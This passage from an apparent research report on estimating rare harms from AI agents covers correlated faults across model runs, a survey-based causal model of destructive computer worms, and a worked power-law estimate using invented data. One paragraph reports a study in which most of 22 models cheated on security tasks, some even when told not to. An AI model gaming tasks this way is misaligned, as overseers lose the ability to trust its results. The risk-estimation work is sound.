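Runs of the same model are not independent, because every copy has the same faults. The table compares two cases in which the average chance of reaching h is one in ten million per run. In the first case, the runs are independent. In the second, the model has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If the fault exists, one run in 100,000 reaches h, and otherwise none do.

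| Number of runs | At least one harmful run, if runs are independent | At least one harmful run, with a possible shared fault | Average number of harmful runs if the fault exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 1,000 |

Assuming independence greatly overstates the chance of any harmful run, but understates the chance of a hundred. If ten million runs were independent, a hundred harmful ones would be practically impossible, but with the shared fault, the chance of about that many is 1%. A hundred simultaneous failures may also do more than a hundred times the damage of one, if the people who repair systems can't keep up. The operator may limit the damage by withdrawing the model after the first failure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, but only if the failures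 don't all happen at once.

AISI's results follow the shared pattern, since each model's runs either all succeeded or all failed. Pooling equal numbers of runs from the three models would give a success rate of 67%, even though two models succeeded every time and the third failed every time.

Different models can have the same fault too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 computer security tasks and checked for cheating. All but one cheated when not instructed against it, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. An operator who uses several companies' models to avoid shared faults may therefore get less protection than expected, although so many models may have cheated partly because these tasks made it easy.

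Shared faults also make a good safety record less reassuring. After ten million independent runs without harm, the 95% upper limit on the chance of harm per run would be about three in ten million. But those runs provide almost no evidence about a fault that appears only in an unusual situation that none of them included.

### Modelling the causes instead

When the record doesn't cover an agent's traits, a researcher can estimate each step toward the harm separately. Halstead and Righetti do this for worms that destroy or encrypt data. They divide possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to within a year. If the result for class i is pᵢ, then

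P(at least one class attacks) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss from the first one.

They conclude that developing what they call elite exploits, very powerful code for breaking into widely used software, is much harder than any other step. Part of their evidence is a natural experiment. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published code of this kind from the US National Security Agency, and both WannaCry and NotPetya used it within two months. Exploit brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for similar code, which they probably wouldn't do if many hackers could write it.

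The estimates come from Halstead and Righetti and from a small survey. They invited 33 people, a mix of computer security experts and "superforecasters", who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in summer 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round that winter. The respondents read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, since seeing them might have influenced the answers. They had no chance to discuss their answers with each other. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The table gives the medians from the second round, in per cent, in the order Halstead and Righetti / experts / superforecasters.

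| Class of attacker | At least one is willing | Able to develop the exploits | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Professional hacker | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
| Ten experienced hackers | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| 100 state-level hackers | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
| 1,000 state-level hackers | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

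Willingness falls as ability rises in the table, but this could reflect the size of each class rather than support the argument that skill and intent seldom coincide. The survey put the number of hobbyists at about a million and the number of top states at about five, so the hobbyist class would almost certainly contain someone willing even if the typical hobbyist were much less willing than a state.

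Multiplying each group's medians puts the yearly chance of an attack at about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. The three groups agree fairly well about ability but disagree widely about willingness, with estimates for teams of ten ranging from 4% to 90%.

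The survey then asked about a hypothetical AI that would enable a quarter of professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. With Halstead and Righetti's other medians unchanged, such an AI would raise the yearly chance of an attack by professional hackers from less than 0.01% to 1.7%. They give these hackers only an 8% chance of completing the rest of the work. If the AI did that work too, the yearly chance of an attack would be 21%. The rest of the work therefore remains an obstacle for hackers who can develop the exploits, at least for individuals. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge, however, that an AI good enough to write the exploits would probably help with the other tasks too.

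For simplicity, the model also gives every member of a class the same ability. A 25% chance that professional hackers can develop the exploits therefore means a 25% chance that all of them can and a 75% chance that none can. If instead a quarter of them could, that would be at least 2,500 people, and the chance that one of them is willing and able to do the rest could be much higher than the model's estimate.

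Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion for the damage from one attack. In their full model, the hypothetical AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected loss from the first attack. When respondents estimated the risk directly, the AI roughly tripled their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. It also raised expected losses from all such attacks that year two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The median expert thought AI would reach the hypothetical system's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

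A reference class of single actors could not have produced these estimates. Halstead and Righetti derive a chance of about 13% a year from two worms that have caused losses of at least $1 billion since 2009, but both worms were the work of states. A causal model can estimate what would happen if an obstacle that has stopped every individual disappeared, but nearly every number in it is a judgement. It seems best to use the human record for the steps that AI leaves mostly unchanged, such as the damage after a successful attack, and to model separately the steps that AI makes easier.

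### Predicting later cases

A researcher can test the method by making an estimate from only the cases known by an earlier year and comparing it with what happened next. The 17 worms on Halstead and Righetti's list allow a simple test of the attempt rate. Six appeared in the four years to the end of 2001, which predicts 4.5 for the next three years. The actual number was seven, a difference well within chance. By the end of 2004, 13 had appeared in seven years, which predicts 35 more by the end of 2023, but only four appeared.

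The prediction for individuals was even worse. Individuals definitely or probably launched eight of the first 13 worms, so the method predicted about 22 more by 2023, but the list gained none. Using only the three that individuals definitely launched, it would still have predicted eight more. The researcher should repeat the test with several cut-off dates, because a single date might fall just before or after a change in defences. Each test should also score attempts, success and severity separately, because a method that fails on attempts may still predict severity well.

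If a method can't predict later human cases from earlier ones, there is little reason to trust it for AI agents. Predicting them well would not prove that the method works for AI agents, so the next step is to predict AI incidents. The researcher should publish the predictions before the incidents happen, along with the period they cover, a rule for which incidents count, and the AI model whose time horizon was used in the conversion. The researcher can then score estimates from the human record and from a causal model on the same cases. A common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the harm reached h and 0 if it didn't.

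The threshold must be low enough for some cases to reach it. At the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing a true rate of 20% from a predicted 10% takes about 85 independent cases, and distinguishing 2% from 1% takes nearly 1,000. There have been about ten AI incidents in which the agent chose the harm, so early tests will have to use outcomes such as any financial loss or any unauthorised access. Incidents involving the same model are not independent, so 85 incidents from three models might provide little more evidence than three independent cases.

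## A worked estimate from raw cases to a stated range

All the data in this example are invented. A researcher has 400 attempts by single actors and has measured the harm from each in arbitrary units. Harm reached a threshold of 10 units in 40 of them, and the best-fitting power law for those 40 has an α of 2.4. The chance that an attempt reaches 1,000 units, or 100 times the threshold, is

0.10 × 100^−1.4 ≈ 0.00016

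or about 1.6 in 10,000. With 40 large cases and this α, the most harmful one should be at about 140 units. The estimate therefore depends on extending the curve to seven times the largest harm that the researcher is likely to have seen.

### Correcting for missing cases

If half of all attempts went unrecorded and none of the unrecorded ones reached the threshold, there were 800 attempts in total. The share above the threshold is then 5% instead of 10%, and the estimate halves to 0.8 in 10,000.

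If a fifth of the large successes are hidden, the 40 known ones imply a true total of 50. The 10 hidden successes also raise the number of attempts to 410, so the estimate increases by slightly less than a quarter, to 1.9 in 10,000. With both corrections, 50 of 810 attempts reached the threshold, and the estimate is 1.0 in 10,000.

Correcting for fame can matter more, because it changes the exponent α. If a case 100 times as harmful as another is 2.5 times as likely to be in the dataset, the true α is 2.6. With the share still at 10%, the estimate falls to 0.6 in 10,000. The same correction would cut the chance of reaching 10,000 units to a quarter.

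### Uncertainty in the exponent

The standard error of α is 1.4/√40, or 0.22. Two standard errors either way give an α between 1.96 and 2.84, and estimates from 12 in 10,000 down to 0.2 in 10,000, a 59-fold range. Including chance variation in the number of large cases widens the range only to about 62-fold.

A different curve would also change the estimate. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, an attack the size of September 11 was one third as likely per event under the log-normal as under the power law. A similar ratio here would give about 0.5 in 10,000. This probably lowers the estimate too much, because the New York attacks were 275 times the threshold and the target here is only 100 times. Clauset and Woodard did not average their curves into one estimate, partly because averaging can hide uncertainty about the shape of the tail and produce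 intervals that are too narrow. The researcher should likewise report the log-normal result separately.

### Restricting the class to short preparations

The original question was about an actor with limited time. Suppose 220 of the 400 actors prepared for 95 days or less, and 15 of them caused large harm. To isolate the loss of precision, also suppose α is still 2.4. The share above the threshold is 6.8%, and the estimate is 1.1 in 10,000.

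With 15 large cases, the standard error of α is 0.36. Two standard errors either way give a range of 0.04 to 30 in 10,000, a 780-fold spread. An exact calculation, which allows for the lopsided error in small samples, gives a spread of about 660-fold, compared with 54-fold for the full dataset.

Restricting the class made the range about 13 times as wide, while none of the corrections changed the estimate by more than a factor of about three. To return to a 59-fold spread, the researcher would need 40 large cases with short preparation. If such cases remained the same share of all attempts, that would require about 590 attempts instead of 220. A tenfold spread would require about 1,840 attempts.

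Clauset and Woodard lost precision in the same way. With a threshold of ten deaths, their 90% interval for the probability of an event the size of September 11 was 20% to 41% for the whole world, but widened to 4% to 50% for economically developed countries. They advise caution with any subset of their data.

The range is narrower for a smaller harm. For 100 units instead of 1,000, the spread is about 8-fold for the full dataset and 28-fold for short preparations. If 100 units would already be serious, the estimate for 100 units is better to publish.

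Adding a condition on access makes the problem worse. Suppose 30 of the 220 actors also had privileged access, and three of those caused large harm. The standard error of α is then 0.81, so a range of two standard errors around 2.4 extends below 1, where the formula no longer describes a probability distribution. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn argues that good figures for two classes can support an inference about their overlap, even without figures for the overlap itself. Many philosophers follow Reichenbach in holding that nothing about the overlap can be inferred this way.

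Estimating the share for actors with both access and short preparation requires an assumption about how the two conditions combine. If 20% of all actors with access caused large harm, access doubles the overall share of 10%, while short preparation multiplies that 10% by 0.68. If these effects multiply, the share for actors with both is about 14%. The sample of three in 30 is too small to test this, because its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%.

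### Pooling across cells

Partial pooling, which pulls each cell's α towards the overall value, can recover some of the lost precision. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) applies it to bank losses, using an example with ten types of risk and ten losses above $1 million in each. Estimating each type separately gave α values from 2.28 to 7.96. Giving each type's own estimate a weight of 0.45 and the average for the whole bank a weight of 0.55 narrowed the range to between 3.32 and 5.86.

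Before pooling, the estimated chance that a loss above $1 million reaches $10 million ranged from one in 19 to one in nine million, depending on the type. After pooling, it ranged from about one in 210 to one in 72,000. The type with the heaviest tail had a low α largely because of a single $9 million loss, and pooling cut its estimated chance to about a tenth of its earlier value. The pooled estimate is better if that loss was bad luck, but it seriously understates the risk if this type really is more dangerous.

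Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, describe this as a trade between bias and variance. In the simplest case, the pooled estimate is

pooled α = c × (α from the cell) + (1 − c) × (common α)

c = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the cell's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true exponents across cells. If τ is zero, all cells have the same tail and c is zero. If τ is very large, c is close to 1 and pooling barely changes the cell's estimate.

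For short preparations, the other cell is the 180 attempts with longer preparation, 25 of which caused large harm. If both cells have exactly the same α, all 40 large cases help estimate it, and the spread for short preparations returns to 59-fold. The spread is about 140-fold if τ is 0.2 and about 320-fold if τ is 0.4. Fairall and Glinnan recommend reporting results for several strengths of pooling, which is sensible here because nobody knows τ.

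The two cells contain too few large cases to measure precisely how much their tails differ. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler, 2021) provides tests of whether several samples have the same exponent. But with 15 large cases in one cell and 25 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the two exponents is about 0.46. A test at the usual 5% level would miss a true difference of 0.9 about half the time, and a difference that large changes the chance of reaching 100 times the threshold by a factor of about 60.

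*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, proposes choosing the class by model selection, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity. One common rule, the Akaike information criterion, would keep a single α here unless the two estimates differed by more than about 0.65. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but having too few cases to justify two exponents doesn't mean the two tails are alike.

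Pooling α is easier to justify for online shops than for single actors. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) analyses experiments on the eBay website and assumes that small changes to the site have almost no effect on whether someone makes a big purchase. It also uses 149 earlier estimates to judge how much tails vary between groups. With single actors, the researcher has only two cells, and extra preparation time may be what makes the largest harms possible. Pooling α across preparation times therefore assumes part of what the researcher is trying to estimate.

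The share above the threshold is 6.8% for short preparations and 13.9% for longer ones. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, so the researcher can keep the two shares separate and pool only the exponent.

### Combining the steps

The table gives estimates per 10,000 attempts. Except in the last row, the ranges come from varying only α, by two standard errors either way.

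| Step | Attempts | Large cases | Estimate | Range | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases only | 400 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 12 | 59-fold |
| With 400 unrecorded attempts | 800 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 6 | 59-fold |
| With 10 hidden successes | 410 | 50 | 1.9 | 0.3 to 15 | 59-fold |
| With both corrections | 810 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 7 | 59-fold |
| Recorded cases, α raised to 2.6 for fame | 400 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 5 | 59-fold |
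| 95 days or less, no pooling | 220 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.04 to 30 | 780-fold |
| 95 days or less, pooled with τ = 0.4 | 220 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.06 to 19 | 320-fold |
| 95 days or less, pooled with τ = 0.2 | 220 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.09 to 13 | 140-fold |
| 95 days or less, same α for all | 220 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 8 | 59-fold |
| 95 days or less, τ = 0.2, both corrections and their errors | about 446 | about 19 | 0.7 | 0.05 to 9 | 170-fold |

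Changing one choice at a time can hide how choices interact. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) measures the importance of a choice by changing it while the others stay fixed, recording how far the answer moves, and repeating this for every combination of the others. In this example, adding the hidden successes raises the estimate by 22 or 23%, whether or not the researcher also adds the unrecorded attempts. But the uncertainty in α produces a 59-fold spread on the full dataset and a 780-fold spread once the class is restricted to short preparations, so a researcher who tested α only on the full dataset would miss the larger spread.

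Such choices often change published results. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a project in which analysts reanalysed 100 social science findings at least five times each, using the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result.

Running every possible combination of choices can make the result look more uncertain than it is, because some of the choices may be bad. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) advises leaving out combinations that make no sense and, ideally, having independent experts check the list before the analysis. Here, an analysis that assumes no attempts went unrecorded belongs in the table as a starting point, but it should not count toward the final range.

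The final range also has to include the errors in the corrections. Murray and colleagues give each quantity in their risk models a most likely value and an interval, then run a simulation that draws from all of them at once. Suppose the most likely number of unrecorded attempts is 400 (range 100 to 1,000), the most likely number of hidden successes is 10 (range 0 to 20), and short preparations have their proportional share of both. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale gives the last row of the table. The errors in the corrections and the share together widen the spread from about 140-fold to 170-fold, so most of the uncertainty still comes from α.

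### What to publish with the estimate

Researchers who estimate deaths and disease worldwide also combine incomplete data from many sources. *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) lists 18 items that such studies should report, including any exclusions made case by case, known biases in the data, the results of sensitivity tests, and which sources of uncertainty the range leaves out. The guidelines also call for the data in a usable file and access to the computer code. Stevens and colleagues stress that following the list allows an informed reader to judge a study but doesn't show that the study is good.

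An estimate of single-actor harm needs at least the six items below.

| Item | Statement for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Class | Attempts by single actors who prepared for 95 days or less, at any resource level |
| Frame | The lists searched, the countries and years they cover, and the number of cases excluded under each rule |
| Unit | One row per plan; a probability per attempt, not per year |
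| Corrections | 400 unrecorded attempts (100 to 1,000) and 10 hidden successes (0 to 20) in the full dataset, applied in proportion; none for fame above the threshold |
| Range | 0.7 in 10,000, with a range of 0.05 to 9; includes errors in α, the share and the corrections, with τ set at 0.2; leaves out the choice of curve and threshold |
| Most important assumption | The power law continues to 1,000 units, although the largest recorded harm is probably near 140 |

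ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for written analysis in the US intelligence agencies, require analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, analysts should also name evidence that would change their judgement. In the worked example, if nobody with the recorded resources could cause more than 500 units of harm, the true chance of reaching 1,000 is zero, which is outside the published range. A credible account of the money, equipment or access needed to cause 1,000 units could show whether such a limit exists.

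The estimate should also be a number. The lowest of ODNI's standard phrases for probabilities, "almost no chance" or "remote", covers 1 to 5%. The top of the range here is below 0.1%, so the scale has no phrases for distinguishing one in 1,100 from one in 200,000.
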